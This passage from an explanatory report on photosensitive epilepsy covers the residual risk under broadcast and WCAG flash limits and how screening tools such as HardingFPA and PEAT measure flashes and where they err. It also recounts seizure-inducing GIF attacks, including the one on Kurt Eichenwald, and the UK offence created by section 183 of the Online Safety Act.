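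### How much risk remains

*Characterizing the Flashing Television Images that Precipitate Seizures* (Binnie, Emmett and colleagues, 2002) reports work that contributed to the ITC's 2001 revision. It combines clinical studies, statistics on ordinary broadcast pictures, and video sequences linked to seizures. It also estimates the residual risk, the share of photosensitive people who would still respond to content that meets a limit.

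The starting group consisted of people who would respond to the most provocative flicker on a 60-inch television. The estimates apply one limit at a time and keep everything else at its most provocative. About 3% of the group still respond if the flashes slow to three a second, a figure that comes from Harding and Jeavons's 170 patients. About 7% respond if the change in luminance falls to 20 cd/m², and 39% respond if the flashing area shrinks to 25% of the screen. The last figure agrees with Harding and colleagues, who write that the area limit protects about 60% of the people at risk.

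Multiplying the three factors gives 0.03 × 0.07 × 0.39 = 0.0008, or about 0.08%. Jordan and Vanderheiden report Binnie and colleagues' overall estimate as 0.1% and say that the model treated them as independent, so the estimate is almost certainly this product rounded up.

Independence here means that people who respond to slow flashes are no more likely than others in the group to respond to faint or small ones, which is doubtful. Some patients respond to almost any flash rate, and people with brains that excitable may well be sensitive to faint and small flashes too. In the extreme case, all of the 3% who respond to slow flashes would also respond to faint and small ones, so the share sensitive in all three ways would be 3% rather than 0.08%. In a country of 60 million people, about 15,000 would have photosensitive epilepsy at the usual rate of 1 in 4,000. If all of them belonged to the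 starting group, 0.08% would be 12 people and 3% would be 450.

The 3% figure could also be too high, because someone who responds to slow flashes when they are bright and fill the screen might not respond when they are slow, faint and small all at once. The experiments generally changed one factor while keeping the others highly provocative, so they provide little evidence about such combinations. If weakening a flash in one more respect never makes it more dangerous, 3% is an upper bound for content at or below all three limits.

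The 0.1% estimate also applies only to content that meets all three limits, but the rules accept content that meets just one. The estimated residual risk is up to 3% for a video that passes only because its flashes are slow enough, up to 7% for one that passes only because its flashes are faint enough, and up to 39% for one that passes only because the flashing area is small enough. Few programmes come close to these extremes by accident, but passing the test does not by itself show that the risk is as low as 0.1%.

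Jordan and Vanderheiden also give a lower figure for area, 23%, for a 60-inch television whose central quarter flashes. They calculated it with Binnie and colleagues' model but do not reconcile it with the 39%. Viewing distance may explain part of the difference, since they placed the viewer five screen heights away, and their estimate for a slightly larger television at 3.2 screen heights is 42%. They may also have chosen a different starting group, since they defined a full-screen flash by an angle based on screen height. Using 23% instead of 39% lowers the product from 0.08% to 0.05%, so the percentages are more useful for comparing screens within one calculation than as absolute risks.

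### Why WCAG limits area by visual angle

The larger a flash looks, the more likely it is to trigger a seizure, and a quarter of a small, distant television looks much smaller than a quarter of a monitor on a desk. WCAG therefore measures a flash's area as a solid angle, the share of the view in all directions that the flash fills. Solid angles are measured in steradians, and the whole sphere around a viewer is 4π (about 12.6) steradians.

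A circle 10 degrees wide in the centre of the view measures about 0.024 steradians. The limit is a quarter of this, 0.006 steradians, which is the area of a circle 5 degrees wide. Such a circle is about 17 centimetres across on a television two metres away, but only 6 centimetres across on a monitor at 68 centimetres. The other rules' limit of 25% of the screen began as a practical substitute for this angle at the viewing distances of the time. Jordan and Vanderheiden's estimates show how far the two have drifted apart:

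| Screen and viewing distance | Share of the screen equal to 0.006 steradians | Sensitive people still at risk if the central 25% flashes |
|---|---|---|
| 20-inch television, 7 screen heights away | 21.2% | 12% |
| 60-inch television, 5 screen heights away | 10.9% | 23% |
| 65-inch widescreen television, 3.2 screen heights away | 4.5% | 42% |
| Phone at 32 cm | 10.5% | 23% |
| Tablet that a child holds at 37 cm | 3.2% | 51% |
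| 19-inch monitor at 68 cm | 2.6% | 57% |
| 27.5-inch monitor at 76 cm | 1.9% | 67% |
| Virtual-reality headset | 0.3% | 100% |

Viewers can look at any part of a screen, so WCAG applies its limit to every possible 10-degree circle. Flashes may fill no more than a quarter of any such circle, which still permits several flashing areas if they are far enough apart. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that, on the 19-inch monitor, a single flashing circle of 0.006 steradians would leave 9.8% of sensitive people at risk. The figure is 15.8% for a worse arrangement, with separate areas that together just reach WCAG's limit, and 57% under the 25%-of-screen rule. All three estimates assume the most provocative flash rate and luminance, so they apply to content that passes only because its flashing area is small enough.

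The 57% figure may be too low. Harding and colleagues state that once flicker affects 10 degrees of the visual field, enlarging the area further makes little difference. The central quarter of that monitor is about 15 degrees wide and 12 degrees high, so it covers the whole 10-degree circle. If they are right, the 25% rule would protect hardly anyone in front of such a monitor. WCAG's rule is safer in either case.

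By the same estimates, the 25% rule protects nobody in a virtual-reality headset from flashes that exceed the other two limits, because a quarter of the picture is so large. Jordan and Vanderheiden recommend WCAG's area limit for headsets. They found no published case of a headset provoking a seizure in a photosensitive person, but they cite a study in which flashes in a headset produced photoparoxysmal responses similar to those from the standard lamp test.

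A visual angle is harder to check than a percentage because a web designer does not know how large the viewer's screen is or how far away the viewer sits. WCAG suggests treating a block of 341 by 256 pixels, on a screen of 1,024 by 768, as roughly equal to the 10-degree field. Screens have since become sharper, so Jordan and Vanderheiden propose a square with sides of 416 "CSS pixels", a unit that web browsers scale to the device. They also advise testing a video at its largest likely display size, since a clip that is harmless as a thumbnail may be hazardous at full screen.

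### Gaps in the limits

Many screens are now brighter than the 200 cd/m² on which most of the rules are based. On a screen set to a peak of 500 cd/m², a change that software records as 20 is actually 50. Leading phones typically reach 600 to 1,000, and more for highlights in HDR video, but people seldom choose settings that bright indoors. In a study of home television, viewers with an average age of 22 preferred a peak of 160 cd/m². Those with an average age of 71 preferred 248, but few people of that age are photosensitive. Jordan and Vanderheiden conclude that the limit of 20 is still reasonable when the screen a video will appear on is unknown. Software inside a device could use the screen's actual brightness.

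Setting a limit for dark rooms is harder because dark-adapted eyes respond to smaller changes in brightness. White on a cinema screen is only 48 cd/m² but looks bright. Reducing the limit in proportion would give 4.8 cd/m², though nobody knows whether that would protect people equally well. The Epilepsy Society lists cinema among the unlikely triggers. Jordan and Vanderheiden agree that it has generally been safer than home viewing, but they note that several recent feature films have caused seizures, and studios responded with warnings and sometimes new edits.

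None of the rules specifies how quickly a change must happen to count as a transition. This mattered less at 25 or 30 frames a second, when a sudden change usually took one frame. At 120 frames a second the same change can extend over four or five frames, and software that compares only neighbouring frames may miss it. Software could also wrongly count a gentle fade lasting 750 milliseconds as part of a flash. Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest that a transition should take no more than 66 milliseconds. They also suggest adding together parts of the screen that change in the same direction within 20 milliseconds of each other. They call both figures working values, because no experiment with photosensitive people has tested them.

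Motion creates a similar difficulty. When a train passes the camera, each point on the screen becomes lighter and darker in turn, although viewers see movement rather than flashing. The ITU's example measuring procedure corrects for motion first, but none of the rules sets the speed at which an object's motion starts to act like flicker.

Long sequences are perhaps the clearest gap. The ITU warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk "even when it complies with the guidelines", and Ofcom and ISO give similar warnings. None of them sets a stricter limit on rate, luminance or area for such sequences, so a minute at exactly three flashes a second passes. The evidence needed to set one is missing because laboratories usually present flashes in separate five-second bursts and do not vary the luminance or area.

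The limits are also easiest to apply to a finished video. What appears on the screen in a video game depends on the player, so Harding and colleagues accepted that their recommendations could cover only "typical pathways of play".

### Which limits are binding

The ITU's recommendation is advice to broadcasters and producers, and ISO's standard binds only those who adopt it or are required to follow it by contract or law. Ofcom's limits have more force because the British broadcasting code requires compliance, except when there are justified editorial reasons.

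WCAG is also voluntary, but many countries have written its criteria into their accessibility regulations. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act applies them to government websites and to software and electronic documents that the government buys or produces. In the European Union, the technical standard EN 301 549 does the same for public bodies. The W3C has kept versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 in force, so the test for red flashes depends on which version a law cites. A stricter WCAG criterion, 2.3.2, prohibits anything that flashes more than three times a second, whatever its size or brightness.

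## Harding's analyser and the screening of finished video

Checking a video against these limits by eye is slow. Jordan and Vanderheiden report that a person needed 30 to 60 minutes to go through one minute of suspect video frame by frame. The checker would also have to repeat part of the work after every re-edit. Routine checks became practical only when software could do the measuring.

### The main tools

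The best-known screening tool is the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyser, or HardingFPA, which Cambridge Research Systems has sold since 2001. It checks television programmes and video games for luminance flashes, red flashes and stripes. Some manufacturers license its engine for their own quality-control products, and others write their own. Netflix publishes a list of approved tools from seven companies. Three use Harding's engine, and the other four each use a different one. The industry often calls any such check a "Harding test", so a video described as having passed one may not have been checked with Harding's software.

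Knisely (2009), in *Software tool helps Web developers identify seizure-causing content*, announced the Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT), a free tool for websites. It came from the Trace Center, a research group then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and now at the University of Maryland. PEAT runs an earlier version of Harding's engine, adapted to WCAG 2.0. According to the Trace Center's *Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT) User Guide*, it can record a browser window or open a video file of up to two gigabytes, about six minutes of recording. It does not check for stripes, and its makers did not design it for commercial video or games.

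PEAT version 1.6 dates from October 2016, according to the Trace Center's *PEAT Release Notes*, and the program still applies the test for red flashes that the W3C replaced in 2023. J. Bern Jordan is writing an open-source replacement because PEAT is "breaking in slow motion", according to the Trace Center's *D2* project page. The replacement had no release date in October 2022, according to the Trace Center's *A case study of a strobe GIF and photosensitive epilepsy* (2022), and it apparently had not come out by December 2026. That month, Frenzel (2026) reviewed the options for website testers in *Testing flashing content for accessibility issues*, and the only version of PEAT available was still the old Windows program.

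Newer open tools partly fill the gap. Electronic Arts (2023) released the source code of IRIS, which finds risky frames in recorded video. Electronic Arts' *2024 accessibility patent pledge* describes a plugin that runs the same analysis inside a game while its developers play it. However, Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that IRIS does not strictly follow any of the five sets of rules. Apple's open-source flash detector, which is part of a playback filter, does not either, so passing either program's check does not prove that a video meets a particular standard.

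### How the software reaches a verdict

The software begins by converting the stored red, green and blue of each pixel, typically numbers from 0 to 255, into luminance. In PEAT's version, it divides each number by 255 to get v and then calculates

((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4,

or v / 12.92 for very dark values. It combines the results, R, G and B, into a relative luminance:

L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.

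Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. On a screen with a peak of 200 cd/m², the luminance is 200 × L.

An error in converting colour to luminance affects every later step. Kothari and Srivastava (2021), in *Flikcer*, describe a browser extension they built as school students in India. It averages the red, green and blue values before converting them, so pure green and pure blue both come out at about 20 cd/m². PEAT's formula gives 143 cd/m² for green and 14 cd/m² for blue.

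Next, HardingFPA corrects for motion before it looks for flashes. It estimates how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame and compares that part with its earlier position. Without this correction, running feet, a shaken coin box or a fast camera pan can cause a false alarm.

To detect transitions, the software then tracks each pixel's luminance, finds the points where it switches between rising and falling, and compares the change from each turning point to the next with the luminance limit.

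A very slow change should not count, so Jordan and Vanderheiden use a working limit of 66 milliseconds. This agrees with their tests of PEAT, which failed videos whose transitions took two frames but passed videos whose transitions took three. At 25 frames a second, a two-frame transition takes 40 milliseconds from its first frame to its last, and a three-frame transition takes 80.

Jordan and Vanderheiden count the 66 milliseconds only until the change reaches 20 cd/m², so the limit excludes fewer fades than one might expect. A picture that brightens evenly from black to 200 cd/m² gains the first 20 cd/m² in a tenth of the total time, so a fade lasting 660 milliseconds would still count as a transition. That is only slightly quicker than the 750-millisecond change that they say does not look like a flash.

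The software next adds up the parts of the screen that change in the same direction at the same time, and ignores the transition if the total area is too small. Jordan and Vanderheiden use 20 milliseconds as a working limit for "at the same time". This is one cycle of flicker at 50 hertz, a cautious estimate of the rate at which flicker begins to look steady. The limit makes no difference at 25 or 30 frames a second, because neighbouring frames are at least 33 milliseconds apart. At 120 frames a second, 15% of the screen might brighten in one frame and another 15% in the next, 8 milliseconds later. The software would treat this as one transition covering 30%.

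Finally, at every frame, the software counts the transitions in the preceding second and fails the video if there are more than six. The one-second window has to slide because fixed blocks could split a burst of seven transitions into four and three, and both blocks would pass. The software counts red transitions separately because pure red and a medium grey can have the same luminance, about 43 cd/m² on a 200 cd/m² screen, and a change between them would then not count as a luminance transition.

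HardingFPA handles area and counting in a different order, which can change whether a video passes. According to its documentation, it first counts the transitions at each pixel, then finds the minimum count among the most active 25% of pixels. Suppose the left half of the screen goes through four transitions and the right half then goes through four more, all within a second. Jordan and Vanderheiden's proposed rule does not require the same pixels to change each time, so it would count eight transitions and fail the video. HardingFPA should pass it, because no pixel has changed more than four times.

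The stricter count seems safer, because a viewer who looks towards whichever half of the screen is flashing would see all eight transitions in the centre of their view. Counting by pixel makes sense for a viewer who looks steadily at the centre of the screen, because the two halves then excite different halves of the brain.

HardingFPA also applies the ITC's limits on stationary stripes, but only to a pattern that stays on the screen for more than half a second. Net curtains and waves on the sea can produce warnings, though they rarely cause a video to fail. According to the documentation, the analyser can also miss a provocative pattern when text or objects in front of the stripes break them into smaller regions.

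### A worked example

Suppose a solid shape covering 30% of a television screen alternates between two greys, with stored values of 128 and 188. On a 200 cd/m² screen, PEAT's formula gives 43.2 cd/m² for the darker grey and 100.6 for the lighter one, a difference of 57.4. The shape switches between the greys seven times in 0.9 seconds, once every 0.15 seconds.

The clip fails. Each change is larger than 20 cd/m², the darker grey is below 160, the shape covers more than a quarter of the screen, and all seven transitions fall within one second. Changing any one of these factors far enough makes it pass:

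| Change to the clip | New measurement | Result under the television limits |
|---|---|---|
| Darken the lighter grey from 188 to 150 | The greys differ by 17.8 cd/m² | Pass |
| Use two very light greys, 232 and 255 | The greys differ by 38.6 cd/m², but the darker one is at 161 | Pass |
| Stop after the sixth change | Three complete flashes | Pass |
| Leave 0.2 seconds between changes | No more than six transitions in any second | Pass |
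| Shrink the shape to 24% of the screen | Less than a quarter of the screen | Pass, with a warning from HardingFPA |

Making the changes more gradual would not be enough. Even if each change took the full 0.15 seconds until the next began, the luminance would change by 20 cd/m² in about 52 milliseconds, within the 66-millisecond working value.

Some of these passes are safer than others. The clip with the smaller shape meets only the area limit, which gives the least protection of the three in Binnie and colleagues' model. HardingFPA labels this clip "Pass with Caution", which protects viewers only if somebody acts on the label.

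The smaller shape would also fail on a website. On a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, PEAT allows flashing in no more than a quarter (21,824 pixels) of any 341-by-256-pixel rectangle. A solid block covering 24% of that screen has about 189,000 pixels and could fill the whole rectangle.

### Where the tools err or disagree

Correcting for motion does not remove every false alarm. In HardingFPA, a rapid pan or zoom can gradually raise the count even when no flash is visible. According to HardingFPA's documentation, these failures are hard to fix, and the editor may have to darken the picture or remove the sequence. Flikcer does not correct for motion, so it can flag a shaking camera as flicker. Kothari and Srivastava leave the user to judge whether the cause is camera shake or real flicker.

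A program that counts a slow fade as a transition can also raise a false alarm. If three quick flashes immediately follow the fade, the program counts seven transitions and fails a video that has only three real flashes.

A program that stores too few frames can miss hazardous videos. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a system by Alzubaidi, Otoom and Al-Tamimi that analyses the signal from a video cable in real time but holds only eight frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.27 seconds of video, about a quarter of the period over which the rules count flashes. Jordan and Vanderheiden warn that the system may miss flashes with irregular timing.

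Flikcer's published code seems likely both to flag safe video and to miss real triggers. It counts single transitions where the rules count pairs, so it reports a possible trigger after four transitions in about a second instead of seven. This may partly explain why it found 145 possible triggers in a ten-minute battle scene from a film. It also counts in consecutive blocks, so it can miss a burst of flashes that is split between two blocks.

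Long sequences are harder to assess because the rules contain a warning about them but no limits, so developers have had to invent their own. HardingFPA fails a video if more than 80% of the frames in the last five seconds came close to failing. "Close" means 0.3 or 0.4 on its own risk scale, and Jordan and Vanderheiden note that the thresholds are unpublished. PEAT's guide gives more detail, setting the level at one third of what a failure requires, in at least 80% of the images over five seconds. But it does not specify whether the third applies to luminance, area or some combination.

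PEAT also treats this result as a warning, since WCAG has no rule on long sequences. The same video could therefore fail in HardingFPA and pass in PEAT, although both run versions of the same engine.

HardingFPA's extended check may also miss a minute of full-screen flashing at exactly three flashes a second, the kind of video for which a stricter limit on long sequences would matter most. According to its documentation, a warning means that flashes are already too fast and too strong but cover too little of the screen. The full-screen video would not meet that description, so it might never trigger the extended check.

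For Japanese television, HardingFPA seems stricter than the guidelines. The guidelines limit scene changes to three transitions a second, and count only transitions across most of the screen towards that limit. In HardingFPA, a single transition of that kind lowers the limit for all transitions in the same second from six to three, so one hard cut followed by three smaller changes in that second would fail.

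Converting a video to a new format or compression method can also change its test result. Cambridge Research Systems' *HardingFPA-X User's Manual* (2010) explains that conversion alters the pixel values even when nobody can see a difference. This could push a borderline video over the limit, so the copy that viewers will receive is the one that should be tested.

The Trace Center showed that display size also matters, using an animated image of a spinning red beacon. The image is 128 pixels square (16,384 pixels), so it cannot reach PEAT's limit of 21,824 pixels however it flashes. At three times the width and height, it failed PEAT's tests for both luminance and red flashes. Several copies close together on a page might also be hazardous.

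The beacon also exposed a weakness in PEAT. The animation runs at 50 frames a second, but PEAT accepts only 25 or 30, so the Trace Center dropped every other frame before testing it. Dropping frames can remove very fast flashes, so the test can miss flashes that are in the video people watch.

### Published tests of accuracy

Few studies give error rates for these tools. Pendyala (2025), in *FlashGuard*, compared a new detector with PEAT on 200 artificial ten-second clips, half of which had failed PEAT's test. The detector measures how much the colours change from one frame to the next, averages this over the clip, and compares the average with a threshold learned from 800 other clips.

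The detector agreed with PEAT on 160 of the 200 clips. It caught 86 of the 100 clips that PEAT had failed and wrongly flagged 26 of the 100 that PEAT had passed. Pendyala considers this a strong result, but the detector would be a poor filter for a large video site. If 1% of 10,000 clips were hazardous, it would catch 86 of the 100 hazardous clips but also flag 2,574 safe ones, so only about 3% of the clips it flagged would be hazardous.

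Many of the errors probably occur because the method relies on one average, which cannot distinguish a few large changes from many small ones, whereas the rules treat size, area and rate separately. The clips also had only a plain background and at most one shape, so real footage, with its cuts and camera movement, could well produce more errors.

Kothari and Srivastava tried Flikcer on only four videos and compared the results with what they expected a neuroscientist to conclude, so their trial demonstrates the tool but does not measure its accuracy.

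Nobody appears to have validated a screening tool on patients. Jordan and Vanderheiden survey more than a dozen tools and mention no such study. The makers of HardingFPA describe its engine as "physiologically defined" and as detecting "only genuine violations", but a violation is a breach of the rules, and a video can break them without causing a response in a given patient. PEAT's results have the same limitation, so a detector that matched PEAT perfectly would also miss anything PEAT misses.

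It is somewhat reassuring that the London 2012 film failed Harding's test, but records of seizures during videos that had passed would be more informative, because they would show what the test misses. Laboratories could also record patients' EEGs while showing them clips just above and just below the limits, as they already do with flashing lamps.

### Screening in practice

British broadcasters require the test as part of programme delivery. Their shared technical requirements come with a list of approved testing devices. If a programme fails, the producer has to re-edit it and test the whole programme again to obtain a certificate. Clearcast, which clears advertisements for commercial channels, tests every advertisement, but these checks don't protect viewers from video that doesn't go through them.

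Netflix requires less testing, routinely checking only its own animation and anime against the ITU's limits, though it may ask for a test of a live-action title. Animation is a sensible priority because artists can create flashes that rarely occur in front of a camera. But live action can also be hazardous, and Netflix's guidance for its productions gives the example of a shot of the sun through a row of trees from a moving car.

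When a title fails the test, Netflix suggests reducing the change in luminance to below 20 cd/m² or slowing the flashes to fewer than three a second. If a correction would harm the creative intent, the production team can leave the scene unchanged and the title can still be released, though Netflix may show a warning.

For HDR video, Netflix tells producers to test a standard-range copy unless they are sure their software supports the ITU's newer HDR limits. Such software exists. The Broadcast Bridge's *Venera’s Pulsar QC Solution First To Offer Photosensitive Epilepsy (PSE) Detection* reports on a product that runs Harding's test on HDR video. A standard-range copy is an imperfect substitute because the conversion compresses the brightest highlights, which can weaken a flash that HDR viewers would see at full strength.

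The largest gap is in the testing of US government websites. Section 508 applies WCAG 2.0 to these websites, which makes its limit on flashing a legal requirement. The Department of Homeland Security certifies "Trusted Testers" to check websites for accessibility by a standard procedure. According to the 2025 training course, which Frenzel quoted on 2 December 2026, the procedure has no tool for checking whether flashing is within safe limits. Testers who find flashing content must mark it "NOT TESTED" rather than pass or fail it.

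PEAT was meant for this job and was developed with a grant from the US Department of Education. General accessibility checkers are no substitute. Frenzel tried five, including axe DevTools and WAVE, on a page that demonstrates flashing text, and none detected the flashing. Testing by hand is risky for photosensitive people, and PEAT does not fully remove the risk, because the tester has to find the flashing content before the program can analyse it.

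## Flashing images sent as attacks

Screening works in television partly because producers want their programmes to pass. Someone who sends flashing images as an attack wants them to cause a seizure, and can seek out people who have said publicly that they have epilepsy. In 2008, internet users flooded the Epilepsy Foundation's message boards with flashing GIFs. According to the New Statesman, the charity had to shut the boards down. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that some have called this one of the first physical attacks over the internet.

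### The tweet to Kurt Eichenwald

Kurt Eichenwald, a Newsweek journalist who had written critically about Donald Trump, was known to have epilepsy. At about 10:15 p.m. on 15 December 2016, he logged in to Twitter at home in Dallas and saw a tweet with a flashing GIF and the words "You deserve a seizure for your post." He immediately had a seizure that lasted about eight minutes. His wife came in within minutes and found the image still flashing. She photographed it, moved him to a safe place on the floor and called the emergency services. His neurologist confirmed to police that the flashing had triggered the seizure. The fullest account of the attack, an FBI agent's affidavit in Hopp's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), also describes physical and mental impairment that lasted many months.

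Jordan and Vanderheiden write that he opened a direct message. According to the affidavit, the GIF was in a tweet, and Twitter played GIFs automatically by default, so he did not have to open anything.

The evidence of intent was unusually clear. The sender had told other users "I know he has epilepsy" and "let's see if he dies". Police took about a month to identify the sender. Twitter's records gave them a prepaid phone number, the phone company's records linked it to an iPhone, and Apple's records led to John Rayne Rivello, a Maryland man. His online storage held the GIF, a list of seizure triggers and an altered copy of Eichenwald's Wikipedia page that showed Eichenwald as dead.

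Finding a charge that fitted was harder. In March 2017 federal prosecutors charged Rivello with cyberstalking, and a Texas grand jury indicted him for assault, listing a tweet, a GIF, an electronic device and his hands as a deadly weapon (Roberts, 2017). *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet* (Curriden, 2017) reports that a judge dismissed the federal charge in November at the prosecutors' request. Rivello's lawyer told The Texas Lawbook that the charge did not match the facts. It may have been weak because the cyberstalking law requires a "course of conduct" of at least two acts, whereas the seizure came from a single tweet.

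The state case continued. Raw Story's *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty* (2019) reports that a Dallas County grand jury indicted Rivello again that December and that he would probably plead guilty. It does not confirm a conviction. In Eichenwald's civil lawsuit, Rivello agreed to pay $100,000, according to Mealey's (2020), and a federal judge in Maryland entered the judgment on 10 September 2020.

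### The attacks of 2019 and 2020

Later attackers aimed at whole communities. In November 2019, during National Epilepsy Awareness Month in the United States, they posted flashing GIFs and videos in tweets that included the Epilepsy Foundation's handle and hashtag. BBC News' *People with epilepsy targeted in Twitter attack* reports that the charity made a criminal complaint. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, the foundation's director of legal advocacy compared the attackers to someone taking a strobe light into a convention of people with epilepsy.

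In *Zach's Law* (2021), the UK's Epilepsy Society told a parliamentary committee about a larger attack on the charity, which began on 13 May 2020. Over 48 hours, the charity and its followers received more than 200 posts with flashing GIFs, as well as violent and pornographic material. Attackers sent GIFs privately to people who had commented on the charity's posts, and targeted people celebrating a period without seizures. One target was Zach Eagling, an eight-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy who was walking laps of his garden to raise money for the charity, but he was unharmed. A newly diagnosed 25-year-old man, whose friends had recommended the charity's account for support, had a tonic-clonic seizure and bit through his tongue. The charity knows of several other seizures but gives no total, and its evidence comes from the people affected rather than from medical records.

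Targeting people with epilepsy greatly increases the harm that one image can do. Hopp quotes an estimate that flashing lights or patterns can trigger seizures in about 3% of people with epilepsy, 120 times the rate of photosensitive epilepsy in the general population. The Epilepsy Society's account had about 27,000 followers. A random group of that size would include about seven people with photosensitive epilepsy, but if even a third of the followers had epilepsy, about 270 of them would be photosensitive.

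### Why broadcast safeguards did not help

British broadcasters check programmes before showing them, but social media users publish clips themselves, and the platform usually acts only after someone has seen a clip and complained. In May 2020 the Epilepsy Society reported individual posts and accounts to Twitter, but the posts stayed up for a considerable time. Pendyala notes that most video platforms do not enforce the flashing limits, which leaves viewers to protect themselves.

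Autoplay makes flashing images harder to avoid because they start before the viewer has decided to watch. A hazardous scene on television ends by itself, usually within seconds, but a GIF repeats until someone closes it or scrolls past, which a person having a seizure cannot do.

Viewers can't rely on looking away either. At the flash rate in the Pokémon episode, a viewer would see about two flashes in the minimum reaction time of 160 milliseconds, which is fewer than most of the limits allow. But someone scrolling through a feed also needs time to recognise the danger and turn away. In rare cases, people have responded to a single bright flash.

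Some platforms let viewers turn off autoplay, but this helps only if they know about the setting and it stays off. An online summary of *Not Only Annoying but Dangerous* (Williams, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 38 photosensitive social media users. Only 22 knew about such settings, and seven said that an update had turned autoplay back on. Eight had been sent dangerous GIFs on purpose. Half had tried to report dangerous content but found no suitable category on any platform. The survey is too small to show how common attacks are, and people who have had a bad experience may have been more likely to take part.

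### What the platforms did

Some of the first measures made flashing images harder to find. Twitter blocked searches for "epileptic", "photosensitive" and "photosensitivity" in its GIF library. GIPHY, a large library of animated images, deleted GIFs that the attackers often used and gave the Epilepsy Society a fast way to report others. This removes the easiest source of flashing images, but it does not stop people who already have a file, as Rivello did. In August 2021 the Epilepsy Society wrote that Twitter still had no way to prevent attacks, although the charity could now alert Twitter's security team directly. Facebook was sympathetic but would not commit to developing software to detect flashing.

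TikTok went further, but accounts differ on how far. According to the Epilepsy Society, a filter that TikTok launched in January 2021 lets users block videos made with TikTok effects that could trigger seizures, but it misses strobe effects added with other software. In 2024, Jordan and Vanderheiden described a broader filter, with TikTok automatically screening uploaded videos and letting users skip any that it flags. TikTok may have extended the filter in the meantime, or the later description may overstate what it does. The difference matters because a platform can recognise its own effects from a record of what the user applied, but it has to analyse the images to find other flashes. In either version, the filter mainly helps people who already know they are photosensitive.

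A platform that screened every upload would also have to account for display size, because checking only the file could miss an image like the Trace Center's spinning beacon.

False alarms are another obstacle. Platforms could limit the harm from them by starting with replies to epilepsy charities and posts that use epilepsy hashtags, where losing a harmless GIF matters little. That would have covered the public posts in the 2019 and 2020 attacks, but not the private messages or the tweet to Eichenwald.

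### Browser tools

Viewers can also run a detector themselves. South, Saffo and Borkin (2021), in *Detecting and defending against seizure-inducing GIFs in social media*, interviewed photosensitive people, reviewed existing protections and built PhotosensitivityPal, a prototype Chrome extension that looks for hazardous GIFs and videos and disarms them while the user browses. They tested it on simulated GIFs, whose flashing is known exactly, and on GIFs from social media, which show how the program performs on real footage. This test is more realistic than Pendyala's, which used only artificial clips.

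PhotosensitivityPal bases its flashing rules on WCAG and its pattern rules on the 2005 proposal by Wilkins, Emmett and Harding. But Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that its area limit is 25% of the screen, which is looser than WCAG's. Most GIFs in a feed fill much less than a quarter of a desktop monitor, so if the program measures a GIF against the whole monitor, it could pass many that would fail WCAG. If it measures against the GIF's own frame, it could flag some that are too small to be dangerous.

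Gravitywell, a technology company in Bristol, launched the unFlash plug-in in September 2021 so that the Epilepsy Society's social media team could record flashing images that appeared on Twitter. The company planned to use these records to train a detector, as it explained in an article for TechSPARK. The store page for Cleverstuff's *unFlash* still describes a logging tool, with seven users and no update since October 2021. The number of users is small partly because the developers chose who could use the plug-in, but nothing on the page suggests that the detector was ever finished.

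Developers need hazardous examples, such as images from real attacks, to build and test a detector, but publishing them would also make them available to attackers. Pendyala found no public collection of seizure-causing videos, so he made artificial clips, which he shares only on request to prevent misuse.

Tools available to everyone have not reached many people either. The Firefox version of West's *Epilepsy Blocker*, which analyses GIFs on web pages and blocks the risky ones, has 66 users. Jordan and Vanderheiden reported in 2024 that West was no longer maintaining his tools. An extension also protects only the browser it is installed in, whereas a device-wide setting that dims flashes covers every app.

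### The UK offence

The Epilepsy Society began campaigning for a specific offence in 2018. Police had told it that existing law would treat these attacks as harassment, and it knew of no successful British prosecution. In July 2021 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended making it an offence to send flashing images to a person with epilepsy in order to cause a seizure. Section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023 created the offence, which came into force on 31 January 2024.

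To convict someone of sending flashing images, prosecutors must prove that the person sent them electronically, intended to harm someone with epilepsy and had no reasonable excuse. If the message was aimed at a particular person, they must also prove that the sender knew or suspected that this person had epilepsy and believed that he or she might see it. If it was posted to a wider audience, they must instead prove that a person with epilepsy would foreseeably be among the viewers. According to a circular to police, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act* (2024), this second test is for speculative posts to many people, like those of 2019 and 2020.

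Harm means a seizure, alarm or distress, so the offence is wider than the one the Law Commission proposed. Nobody has to have had a seizure. The images don't have to play automatically, and sending a link to them also counts. The offence would therefore cover an Instagram attack that the Epilepsy Society describes, in which someone pretending to want professional advice sent a photosensitive person a disguised link to a strobing video. Showing someone flashing images on a phone or other device is a separate offence. The maximum sentence for either offence is five years in prison.

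The Act defines flashing images as images that carry a risk of causing a seizure in a person with photosensitive epilepsy, and it does not refer to any of the numerical limits. Failing a screening test would be useful evidence of that risk, but passing one would not necessarily be a defence, because images within the limits still carry some risk. Read literally, the definition could also include a still picture of bold stripes, though a court might decide that "flashing" excludes it.

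The offence does not cover accidental harm. The New Statesman describes a woman who had a seizure after seeing a cat GIF that another user had posted without malice. That user would have committed no crime. The offence does not cover carelessness either, whereas the Act's offence of sending threats also applies to people who are reckless about causing fear. Licensed broadcasters, recognised news publishers and on-demand programme services are exempt from the sending offence, and healthcare professionals are exempt from both offences when doing their jobs.

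A platform does not count as the sender because a message passes through its service. Someone who sent a flashing clip to hurt a person with epilepsy would be guilty whether they made it with a video generator or found it in a library. But if a generator produced the flashes unprompted and software recommended the clip to a photosensitive viewer, there would be no offence unless somebody had intended harm. Other parts of the Act require platforms to have systems for dealing with illegal content, which could lead them to remove malicious posts faster, but a clip that nobody posted with harmful intent is not illegal under section 183.

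The CPS, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, calls the section 183 offence "epilepsy trolling" in its guidance. There seem to be no widely reported prosecutions under it as of December 2026, though the press could easily miss a minor case. By contrast, the offence of cyber-flashing, or sending unwanted sexual images, came into force on the same day as section 183 and led to a conviction within seven weeks, according to Kingsley Napley's *First cyber-flashing conviction under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2024).

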